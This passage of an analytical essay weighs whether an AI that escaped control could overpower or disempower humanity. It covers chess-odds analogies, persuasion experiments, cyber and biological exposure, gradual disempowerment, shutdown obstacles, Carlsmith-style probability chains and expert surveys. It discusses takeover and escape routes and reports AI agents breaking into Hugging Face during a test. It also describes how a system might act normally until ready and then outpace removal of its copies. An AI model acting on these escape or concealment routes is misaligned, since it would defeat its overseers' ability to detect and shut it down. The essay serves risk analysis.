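An AI system that escaped human control would still have to deal with people trying to stop it. Governments could hunt for it, companies could cut off its computers, and other AI systems could help them. Whether it could overpower people depends partly on which outcomes count. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose their influence over the future. An AI system that couldn't kill everyone might still end up in charge, so showing that extinction is difficult addresses only part of the concern.

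### The gorilla comparison

In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell compared people's position with that of gorillas. Gorillas are far stronger than people, but because people are more intelligent, gorillas' survival now depends on human decisions about logging, hunting and national parks. Russell asked whether people who build machines more intelligent than themselves can expect to keep control of their own future.

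The comparison with gorillas is weaker evidence about raw intelligence than it first seems. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, and for nearly all of that time people were no threat to gorillas as a species. Human brains changed little, but people accumulated tools, farms and guns, and learned to cooperate in large numbers. A lone person without equipment would still lose a fight with a gorilla. Intelligence made human dominance possible, but that dominance took many people a very long time to build.

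Machines might need much less time. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) stresses how much faster circuits are than neurons, but current AI agents finish work only several times faster than people do, so copying is probably the bigger advantage for now. Raising and educating a researcher takes about 25 years, whereas a company that has trained one expert model can run as many copies as its chips allow. The copies start with the same knowledge and can exchange messages instantly.

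The estimate that OpenAI's computers could do the work of 20 million researchers comes from dividing the company's daily capacity by the output of a model doing about a day's research. Chan and colleagues put that capacity at about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day. On a test of AI research, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day.

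10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

Even the low end of the estimate, 2 million, is far above the few thousand researchers that a leading company employs.

But this workforce would run in data centres that the company owns and can turn off. An escaped system that seized a thousandth of the capacity would have the equivalent of 20,000 researchers, or 2,000 on the low estimate. That is worrying, but it is comparable to a large research institute and far smaller than a rival civilisation. A system that took control of the company from inside would have the whole workforce.

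### From smarter to stronger

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, make the most confident case that people would lose. They argue that companies will eventually build superintelligence, that current training methods would give it strange goals, that it would have little reason to keep people around, and that it would easily win any conflict with them. A person can accept the first three claims and still reject the last.

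*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out why Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could overpower people. They argue that it could think faster and remember more than people, copy itself within minutes, and use strategies from undiscovered areas of science. They compare the battle to a cavalry regiment of 1825 meeting a modern army.

That comparison is about technology more than intelligence. Modern soldiers are no cleverer than the cavalrymen, but they have weapons made possible by two more centuries of industry. A modern physicist sent back alone to 1825 would know that machine guns were possible, but she would still lose to the regiment unless she had time to find money, steel and workers. The argument therefore also needs the premise that a superintelligence could turn its intelligence into superior technology before people stopped it.

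Yudkowsky and Soares defend this premise. They expect a superintelligence to replace many experiments with simulations, learn much more from existing data, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Their "best wild guess", quoted in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, is that it would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. Kraus accepts that these methods could greatly speed up research, but doubts they would make every invention easy, especially for a machine only moderately better than people.

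The book also tells a story in which an AI named Sable takes over the world. Kraus objects that Sable's developers do no real safety testing, and that intelligence agencies blame human hackers for all its attacks. At the start of the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis. A proof found with AI settled that problem in November 2026, and by then outside evaluators were working inside the leading companies and several AI break-ins were public knowledge. The world was less careless than the story assumes, though OpenAI still detected its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after it had ended, which was fairly careless.

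The argument doesn't depend on this particular story. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move. Yudkowsky and Soares, who use chess programs as their example, think people would be in the same position against a superintelligence. However, chess players start with equal forces, while an escaped AI would face opponents who own nearly everything.

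### How much an advantage in skill can overcome

Chess players even out a mismatch by removing some of the stronger side's pieces, which they call playing at odds. Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program much stronger than any person, has versions built to play at odds. The results below come from Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) and two of the project's own reports, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Hikaru Nakamura and Jeffery Xiong are among the best fast players in the world.

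| What the program gave up | Each human's starting time | Opponent | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | A few minutes | Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| A rook | 3 minutes | Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Mostly 3 minutes | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A rook | 90 minutes | Strong players, average rating 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| A queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes | Xiong | Lost 14–20 |

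For decades, an extra rook was more than enough for a master to beat any person or computer. The program overcomes the handicap by keeping the position complicated until its opponent makes a mistake. In the games at rook odds in Jerusalem, nobody won with an accuracy score below 97%, and some players lost with scores as high as 92%.

Time matters as much as the rook. In three-minute games, the top grandmasters scored only about 25%, although their average rating was 2714. With 90 minutes, Leela Chess Zero estimates, a player rated about 2400 would break even. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 2700 would then be expected to score

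1 / (1 + 10^(−300/400)) = 0.85

or about 85%. This is an extrapolation, because nobody rated that highly played in Jerusalem. But it suggests that the same advantage against the same program can be nearly worthless or nearly decisive, depending on how long people have to think. People with far more resources than an AI would have good reason to fear a fast conflict and much less reason to fear a slow one.

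People also improve with practice. Jeffery Xiong lost more games than he won on his first day against the chess program that started without its queen, and came out ahead only after returning. No other player came out ahead under the slower time limit, in more than 400 games against masters and grandmasters. People might not get another attempt after losing a conflict with an AI.

Leela also needed practice. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), it improved greatly at knight odds after switching to a network specialised for them, and by December 2025 its odds versions had played over a million games. An AI cannot fight a million practice wars against humanity, but it could practise some of the skills required, such as finding software flaws, and AI developers already train models to do that.

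In other ways, chess is a poor guide to the world. Understanding AI notes that both players can see the whole board and the rules never change, so a program can look many moves ahead, which generals and biologists cannot do. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* strongly favors the program AlphaZero against all the world's grandmasters working together, but those grandmasters have to agree on one move at a time, while eight billion people can do many things at once. The people in Jerusalem also couldn't unplug the computer or ask another program for advice. But the world also gives a machine options that chess doesn't, and it could invent the equivalent of new pieces or persuade some of its opponent's pieces to change sides.

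### Where people are exposed

Computer systems are the easiest target for something that exists only as software. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combine cheap open models with software written for security testing. None of the weaknesses they exploit is new. Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, thinks the danger comes from flaws that organisations have tolerated for years and that attackers can now find on an enormous scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The agency expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*).

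People are behind these attacks, so the attacks are evidence of how exposed society is, not of what an AI would do by itself. AI also helps defenders. The project that maintains Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. However, a fix protects a system only once someone installs it. Suppose attackers need 30 days to exploit a newly published flaw, and a hospital needs 40 days to install the fix. The hospital is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the hospital is exposed for 39 days, even if AI writes the fix instantly. Chan and colleagues expect defence to keep pace with attack better in computing than elsewhere, but note that slow human organisations could still hold defenders back.

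An AI might also get what it needs by persuading people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for it, and rated it again. Compared with a control group, agreement rose by an average of 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would raise agreement by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who had started out opposed.

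The models persuaded people mostly by making many factual claims, which tended to be less accurate as the models became more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The trend across models implies that 100 times as much training compute would add only about 3.2 points. These results give little support to the idea that a machine could become intelligent enough to talk anyone into anything.

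AI models already beat the best human persuaders in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. When the researchers made it write at human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had been coached. The AI's effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 in the conversations the researchers followed up five to ten months later.

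The fading of persuasion would not help much if the AI needed someone to act only once. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a short conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The effect was mostly among people who already supported the cause, and the methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Signing a petition is also a small favour. None of these experiments involved asking people to betray an employer or break the law, and all the participants were paid to take part.

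An escaped system would need only a few helpers. If one person in 10,000 would rent it computers without asking questions, it could find 100 helpers by contacting a million people. But if one person in 100 reported the approach, there would also be 10,000 reports, so mass recruitment would be hard to hide. A system that could pay, or that chose its targets well, would need to contact far fewer people.

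In biology, the attacker has a different advantage. As Chan and colleagues point out, a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, whereas people have to make, distribute and administer a vaccine. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators did not authorise the first vaccines from Western companies until December. Designing the vaccine in a second would have saved only a few days. AI could shorten trials and manufacturing too, but probably not as much. Defences that need no new invention, such as stored masks and cleaner indoor air, are therefore especially valuable. An attacker would also be slowed before any release, because somebody has to do the laboratory work.

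People are also vulnerable through the automated services they rely on. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed what Microsoft estimated to be 8.5 million computers, under 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, even though there had been no attack. If thousands of institutions relied on one AI model for daily decisions, a fault in that model could affect them all at once. A hostile system already running inside them could threaten to stop working without first having to seize anything.

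### Control that people give away

A machine would not need to overpower people who had already handed it control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how this could happen even if no AI disobeyed an order. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI filled all these roles, leaders would have less reason to care what the public wanted. People could still vote or complain, but they could no longer put pressure on leaders by striking, refusing to serve or withholding taxes.

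Kulveit and colleagues argue that these losses would reinforce one another. A company that leaves decisions to AI may beat a competitor that waits for human approval, then use its profits to lobby for weaker rules. A government that depends on the company's taxes may be reluctant to refuse. Each of these choices can make sense to the person making it. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because rulers who do not need to tax their citizens have often felt free to ignore them.

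This account has gaps. People would still own the companies, at least formally, and could use AI to understand and defend their interests. Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy, so strong institutions can survive the loss of one kind of leverage. People still do most jobs in late 2026, and the argument rests more on analogy than on measurement. However, it doesn't require a machine to win a war, which is the hardest premise in Yudkowsky and Soares's case.

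The handover has gone furthest inside AI companies. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic openly intend to leave most AI research to AI, while people read reports and check that the systems are still doing what they should. Piper imagines research teams of hundreds of thousands of agents. If 300,000 agents each wrote one page a day and 3,000 staff divided the reading, each person would have 100 pages a day to read, all written by the systems they were supposed to check. They might finish the reading, but they would have little time to find out whether any of it was true.

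In November 2026 the leaders of these companies argued publicly about the handover. On 25 November, Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both argued for keeping people in charge, but did not name Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering free will. He distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

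Amodei's distinction is clear for a single car, but less so when tasks add up. An AI that recommends which patients to treat first is completing a task. If every hospital uses it and no doctor has time to question it, it is also setting health policy, though nobody voted for that. It would be more useful to ask whether people can still take the decision back. A city could take back control of its traffic lights in an afternoon, but a ministry that had dismissed everyone who understood its benefits system might need years. Altman and Wang's companies also sell systems that take over people's decisions, so their support for human control should be judged by how easily customers can reverse the change.

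### What a machine would still lack

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that intelligence does not automatically bring power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that people can build very capable systems without giving them much power. Engineers already limit what a program can access, require approval for risky actions, and install circuit breakers that stop a process when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly.

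History offers some support for separating intelligence from power. Understanding AI notes that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but neither became powerful. Governments owned the factories and intercept stations, and less brilliant politicians stayed in charge. But Turing couldn't make millions of copies of himself. Most of the scientists also shared their governments' aims, so they had little reason to try to take over.

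Narayanan and Kapoor made a testable prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI now beats expert persuaders at changing opinions and raising money for charity, but neither task required people to harm themselves, so these results don't disprove the prediction. Their argument about power is weaker as a forecast of how companies will behave. Companies can limit an AI's access, but they have been giving AI more access because it is useful.

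A machine would also need people for a long time. Chips wear out, data centres need technicians, and making advanced chips takes specialised equipment and materials from many countries. If 10% of its chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, a machine would lose about half of them in under seven years (0.9^7 is 0.48). A superintelligence that killed everyone before it had robots to do this work would eventually stop running as its hardware failed. Good robots would remove this protection. Even without them, the need for labour gives a machine a reason to keep people alive and working, but no reason to let them make the decisions.

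Some conquerors have won despite starting with few resources. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and in less than three years he had captured the capital of an empire of millions. By then most of his army were local people with their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, and smallpox had killed a large share of the defenders. Humanity has rarely resisted anything as a single force, so an AI with very few resources of its own might also win by joining one side in a human conflict.

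Inventions also take time. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers cannot predict what AI systems they will get because they grow them instead of designing them. *Understanding AI* replies that living things and societies also grew, so perhaps no intelligence could predict them well enough to skip the experiments. That is a fair reply to the claim about DNA, but it leaves open how many experiments a superintelligence would need. AI can already predict the shapes of many proteins that researchers used to spend months determining in a laboratory. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time.

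Defenders will have AI too, so Understanding AI proposes comparing the best AI with people advised by the second-best AI, not with people alone. The gap between the two AIs may be small. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that models anyone can download are about four months behind the leaders. But a runaway could widen the gap. If progress at the leading company became ten times as fast, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of progress at the old pace. The followers would probably speed up as well, especially if they could copy the leader's methods, so 40 months is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

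Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the defending systems might side with the attacker, since people would not know how to control those either. OpenAI's agents cooperated in attacking Hugging Face, but they were working on the same test and had good reason to share what they found. Systems from rival companies, with different training and tasks, seem much less likely to all join one conspiracy without any of them revealing it. Kraus adds that alignment need not be perfect to prevent this. Using several unrelated models, and paying close attention when one of them disagrees, would be a safer defence than relying on copies of a single model.

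Killing everyone would be harder still. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate changes to the climate. It found that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about, because people are so numerous, widely scattered and adaptable, but that it could not be ruled out. A disease that killed 99.99% of 8.3 billion people would leave 830,000 alive. To succeed, an AI would need the aim of killing everyone, control over the necessary physical systems, enough skill at deception to get people's help without being caught, and a way to keep running once people were gone.

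The RAND study is good evidence against the idea that extinction would follow quickly from any serious loss of control. It is less reassuring about a machine far more intelligent than the researchers, who could assess only the methods they knew about. A machine that wanted control could also win without killing everyone, by making resistance too dangerous, and most conquerors have wanted to keep their subjects alive.

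### Whether people could simply switch it off

All this would matter much less if someone could shut the model down. Its developer can do that when the model runs only on the developer's own machines, whatever reason the model has to keep running. Shutting it down is harder when it runs on other machines.

| Where the system is running | What people would have to do | What might stop them |
|---|---|---|
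| On its developer's machines | Cut the power or block its access | Nobody notices the danger in time |
| On stolen or rented computers | Find and remove every copy | New copies appear faster than people remove them |
| Inside hospitals, banks and power grids | Replace its work, then shut it down | The shutdown itself would do great harm |

People first have to know that something is wrong. OpenAI could have stopped its agents when the alert came in June 2026, but the staff on call saw no need. A capable system could make that mistake more likely by behaving normally until it was ready. It could also produce evidence that was confusing rather than clear. If a system earns millions a day, managers may hesitate to shut it down over a few odd messages, particularly if the last three alarms were false.

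Once a system has escaped, the outcome depends on whether it copies itself faster than defenders can remove the copies. Suppose the number of copies grows by half each week, and defenders then remove a quarter of them. The number rises by 12.5% a week (1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125) and more than triples in ten weeks. If defenders remove half of the copies each week instead, the number falls by 25% a week, and after ten weeks only about 6% of the original number are left. For now, leading models need specialised chips, which makes the copies easier to find. This protection will weaken if equally capable models continue to become able to run on cheaper machines.

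To remove the copies, companies and countries that may not trust one another would have to cooperate. A government that shut down its own data centres would give up its best defensive AI while a rival's data centres kept running. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments agree emergency procedures with data-centre operators in advance, including ways to pause particular AI research projects without closing everything. A targeted pause would be much easier to order than a national shutdown, and people would be more willing to use it on uncertain evidence.

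An off switch that works may still be unusable if society depends on the system it shuts down. Shutting down an AI that balances the electricity grid could cause the blackout that people were trying to prevent. Hospitals deal with a similar problem by keeping backup generators and testing them regularly. An institution that relies on AI could likewise run without it for a day every few months, with staff who still know how to do the work. If it couldn't get through the day, it would learn this while it could still hire and train people to take over.

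## How to combine the steps into a probability

The most common mistake in combining the steps is to estimate the probability of the whole prediction (a runaway, then a self-aware machine, then an escape) and treat it as the probability of an escape. The whole prediction can't be more probable than any one of its parts, because each part happens in every future where all three do. Doubts about a runaway or about machine consciousness make the whole prediction less likely, but they may barely change the chance of an escape.

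Suppose, purely for illustration, that a runaway has a 30% chance of happening. Suppose also that machines escape control in 40% of the futures with a runaway and 10% of those without one, since faster progress leaves less time for testing. The chance of an escape is then

0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19

or 19%. If there is also a 10% chance that the machine has experiences, and this makes no difference to the rest, the chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 1.2%. A person with these views could honestly call the film version very unlikely while expecting an escape in about one future in five.

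| Change in belief | Whole story | Escape alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 19% |
| Chance of experiences falls from 10% to 1% | 0.12% | 19% |
| Chance of a runaway falls from 30% to 10% | 0.4% | 13% |
| Both | 0.04% | 13% |

Even if this person were certain there would be no runaway, they would still put the chance of an escape at 10%. To go much lower, they would need reasons to think escape itself is less likely, such as better monitoring. The calculation changes if "self-aware" means situational awareness, because a machine would need some of that to get around its operators. But models already have a good deal of it, so this requirement can't offer much protection.

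### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to work through the argument step by step. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some work that brings power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans, using an accurate enough model of what would happen if they gained power over people. The argument does not require AI to reach a runaway point or be conscious.

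Carlsmith asked how likely such systems were to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning roughly an event that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. He gave each step a probability assuming all the earlier steps were true.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
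| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power this way, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
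| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% in the middle column is Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that AI would do a trillion dollars of damage in this way if the first three steps were true. He gave those steps only a 21% chance of all being true, so his overall estimate for that damage was much lower than 65%.

He doubted steps 3 and 5 the most. At step 3, he thought that developers might remove most of the tendency to seek power by selecting strongly against it in training, and that ordinary tests would reveal many of the remaining problems. At step 5, he noted that a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and that people might respond effectively after damage on that scale.

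The answer depends heavily on those two steps. Someone who gives each of them 80% instead of 40%, and agrees with everything else, gets 21%, while someone who gives each of them 10% gets 0.3%. These results differ by a factor of 64, although neither person's view of any single step is eccentric. When Carlsmith tried low and high values throughout, his total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

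In May 2022 he added a note that his total had risen above 10%. Better AI can't explain all of that rise, because even if the first two steps were certain, the other four in the original table would multiply to only 9.9%. A higher total requires a higher probability for a later step or some allowance for routes the table leaves out. Capability gains since then make the first two steps much more likely than they seemed in 2021, but for the same reason they can at most nearly double the old estimate. The break-ins of 2026 are more directly relevant to step 3.

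### Long chains and vivid stories

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can give a low number for almost any subject. Suppose an argument has ten steps, each with a 99% chance of being true given the earlier ones. The conclusion then has about a 90% chance. Someone reluctant to go above 90% might assign 90% to each step and get 0.9^10, or about 35%. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and Carlsmith accepted that his own estimate might suffer from it.

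People may also estimate a step's probability without properly imagining that the earlier steps have come true. If step 4 is true, for example, companies have probably ignored several warnings already. That makes them more likely to ignore the next one and keep using AI systems that have done great damage, which might seem unlikely when considered alone. If someone gives a step 20% when it should get 60% given the earlier steps, the final probability will be a third of what it should be.

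A single chain of steps also leaves out other routes to the same result. In the illustration above, escape has a 19% chance. If an escaped machine then has a 20% chance of overpowering people, that route contributes 3.8%. But people could also hand over control to a machine that hasn't escaped. If that has a 5% chance of happening in the remaining 81% of futures, it adds about 4 percentage points, which more than doubles the total.

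Vivid stories cause the opposite error. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that such a suspension would follow. The second group gave the higher probability, although its question required both events to happen. The invasion provided a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine. In the same way, a story about a machine that deceives its makers, steals money and designs a virus can become more convincing with each added detail, even though each one makes the whole story less probable.

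Carlsmith warned that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to happen. He tried a version with only three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, because he already knew the first answer and was trying to be consistent.

A probability estimate can depend as much on which outcome, disaster or survival, is assumed to need a chain of events as on the length of the chain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting. According to a comment on the post, though, the worried group's own summary began with the claim that avoiding extinction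 requires many things to go right. If five safeguards each had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, and survival required all five, the chance of survival would be 59%. If any one were enough, the chance of disaster would be one in 100,000. Multiplying the probabilities therefore settles very little until people agree on whether one safeguard can make up for another's failure.

A reader can guard against both errors by estimating the probability twice, once by multiplying the steps and once by judging the outcome directly. If the answers are 3% and 30%, it would be better to look for the source of the gap, either a step whose probability seems too low or a missing route. Averaging the two answers would hide the disagreement.

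### Updating on an incident

New evidence should change an estimate by an amount that depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the danger is real. Suppose someone starts with a 10% chance that it is, and then sees an event that is three times likelier in that case. Out of 1,000 possible futures, the danger is real in 100. If the event happens in 60% of those and in 20% of the other 900, it happens in 60 dangerous futures and 180 safe ones. The new probability is

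60 / (60 + 180) = 0.25

or 25%. It's quicker to use odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by three gives 3 to 9, which is also 25%.

The result depends on the ratio of three, and people who choose different ratios can move in opposite directions after the same incident. Three people might all have put the danger at 10% before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The first agrees with Cotra that the agents' motives are a warning of worse to come, judges the break-in three times as likely if the danger is real, and moves to 25%. The second thinks that badly isolated tests with impossible tasks would have led to a break-in either way, and stays at 10%. The third thinks that really dangerous agents would have hidden until they were ready, so a clumsy break-in is half as likely if the danger is real, and falls to about 5%.

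They have all done the arithmetic correctly. Their disagreement is about the ratio, and experiments can help settle it. In Anthropic's reruns, for example, stronger signs that the targets were real barely changed what one model did, which makes an innocent misunderstanding a weaker explanation.

Agreeing on the likelihood ratio wouldn't necessarily bring people's estimates closer either. At the end of the 2023 project, the median sceptic gave AI a 0.12% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave it 20%. If both saw an event they considered three times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, their estimates would rise to 0.36% and 43%. The gap between them would more than double in percentage points.

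The project's participants spent eight weeks reading and debating, and they could summarise one another's arguments well, but they barely converged. The Forecasting Research Institute also had them look for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the sceptics and the worried participants. The sceptics tended to want real demonstrations of harm, while the worried participants cared more about the results of research on controlling AI, so evidence that would move one group might not move the other.

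It is easy to cheat in these calculations by counting only the alarming events or by counting the same evidence several times. If an event would raise the estimate, its absence should lower it. In the example above, the event fails to happen in 40 dangerous futures and 720 safe ones, so its absence should lower the estimate from 10% to about 5%. Three independent incidents, each with a ratio of three, would raise the estimate from 10% to 75%. But if all three happened because companies had set up their security tests badly, they should count for little more than one.

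### What experts and forecasters have said

The largest body of opinion comes from AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters estimated various threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The institute now also polls a standing panel, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's answers from May and June of this year.

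| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues: 1,321 researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| The same survey: 661 others | Human inability to control AI causes the same | None | 10% |
| The same survey: 655 others | AI advances cause the same | 100 years | 5% |
| Tournament: domain experts, 2022 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 12% |
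| Tournament: superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2100 | 2.1% |
| Panel: experts, 2026, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| Panel: experts, 2026, if it is rapid | The same | 2100 | 10% |

The researchers' answers contain something very like the conjunction error. Inability to control AI is only one of the ways AI might cause extinction or disempowerment, so the answer in the second row (10%) should be no higher than the answer in the first (5%). Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so no individual was inconsistent. But Grace and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so mentioning a specific cause probably raised the answers, as mentioning the invasion of Poland did.

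The researchers also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. On the first question the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers. The wording covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so headlines that report a "5% chance of extinction" misstate the question the researchers answered.

Only 15% of the people invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, responds well to this concern in its *FAQ*. The invitation didn't mention risk, and almost everyone who started the survey finished it. Among people who had thought little or not at all about the effects of machines smarter than humans, the median was still 5%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the wider complaint that focusing on such scenarios distracts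 from present harms, including discrimination and threats to privacy.

It is harder to know whether someone who answers 5% believes the chance is 5%. In a separate study, researchers showed college graduates examples such as the chance of dying by lightning, then asked them for the chance of AI causing extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were almost a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages. AI Impacts replies that someone who meant one in a million would have typed 0% or 1%, and that AI researchers are used to numbers. This reply seems right for large differences, but few people can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 5% chance when the event has never happened.

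The tournament ran from June to October 2022. The median forecast for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6% among experts in the relevant fields and 1% among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the groups were furthest apart on AI and that few people changed their minds, even though participants could earn money for persuading others. The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. About half of the experts dropped out before the end.

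Superforecasters have records of accuracy, but mostly on questions that resolve within two years. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by 2025, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. That counts somewhat against the superforecasters' low figures on AI. But according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, people's accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk. The speed of AI was also not the main disagreement between the two groups in the 2023 project. Both thought AI would very probably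 exceed people at nearly all paid intellectual work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would happen afterwards.

The newer panel's most useful result is that the same experts gave a catastrophe a 2% chance if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if by then it matched or surpassed the best people at both intellectual and physical tasks. Someone who gives the second, rapid scenario a 25% chance and the first the other 75%, ignoring everything in between, would get about 4% overall. The difference between the two figures is probably more trustworthy than either figure alone, because whatever makes an expert too pessimistic or too optimistic is likely to affect both answers. The question wasn't specifically about loss of control, though, so the answers may include people using AI to kill.

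Changing the size of the disaster changes the answer even more. The same panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts polled in late 2025 gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic" outcomes within five years. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democratic norms. Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion of damage, so the result is less alarming than it sounds next to the figures in the table.

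Who chooses to answer matters just as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event before it began, using a question similar to the first one the researchers were asked. The median answer was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. People who spend an evening hearing about AI and extinction are not typical, even of people who know a lot about AI. Expertise in building AI may not be enough to make an estimate reliable either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers had had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety.

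These figures are good evidence that some people who understand AI take the danger seriously. We can't use them to estimate how often such disasters happen, because there is no record to count from, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that. If thousands of researchers have read the same few arguments, their average estimate may be little better than one careful reader's.

### Personal estimates

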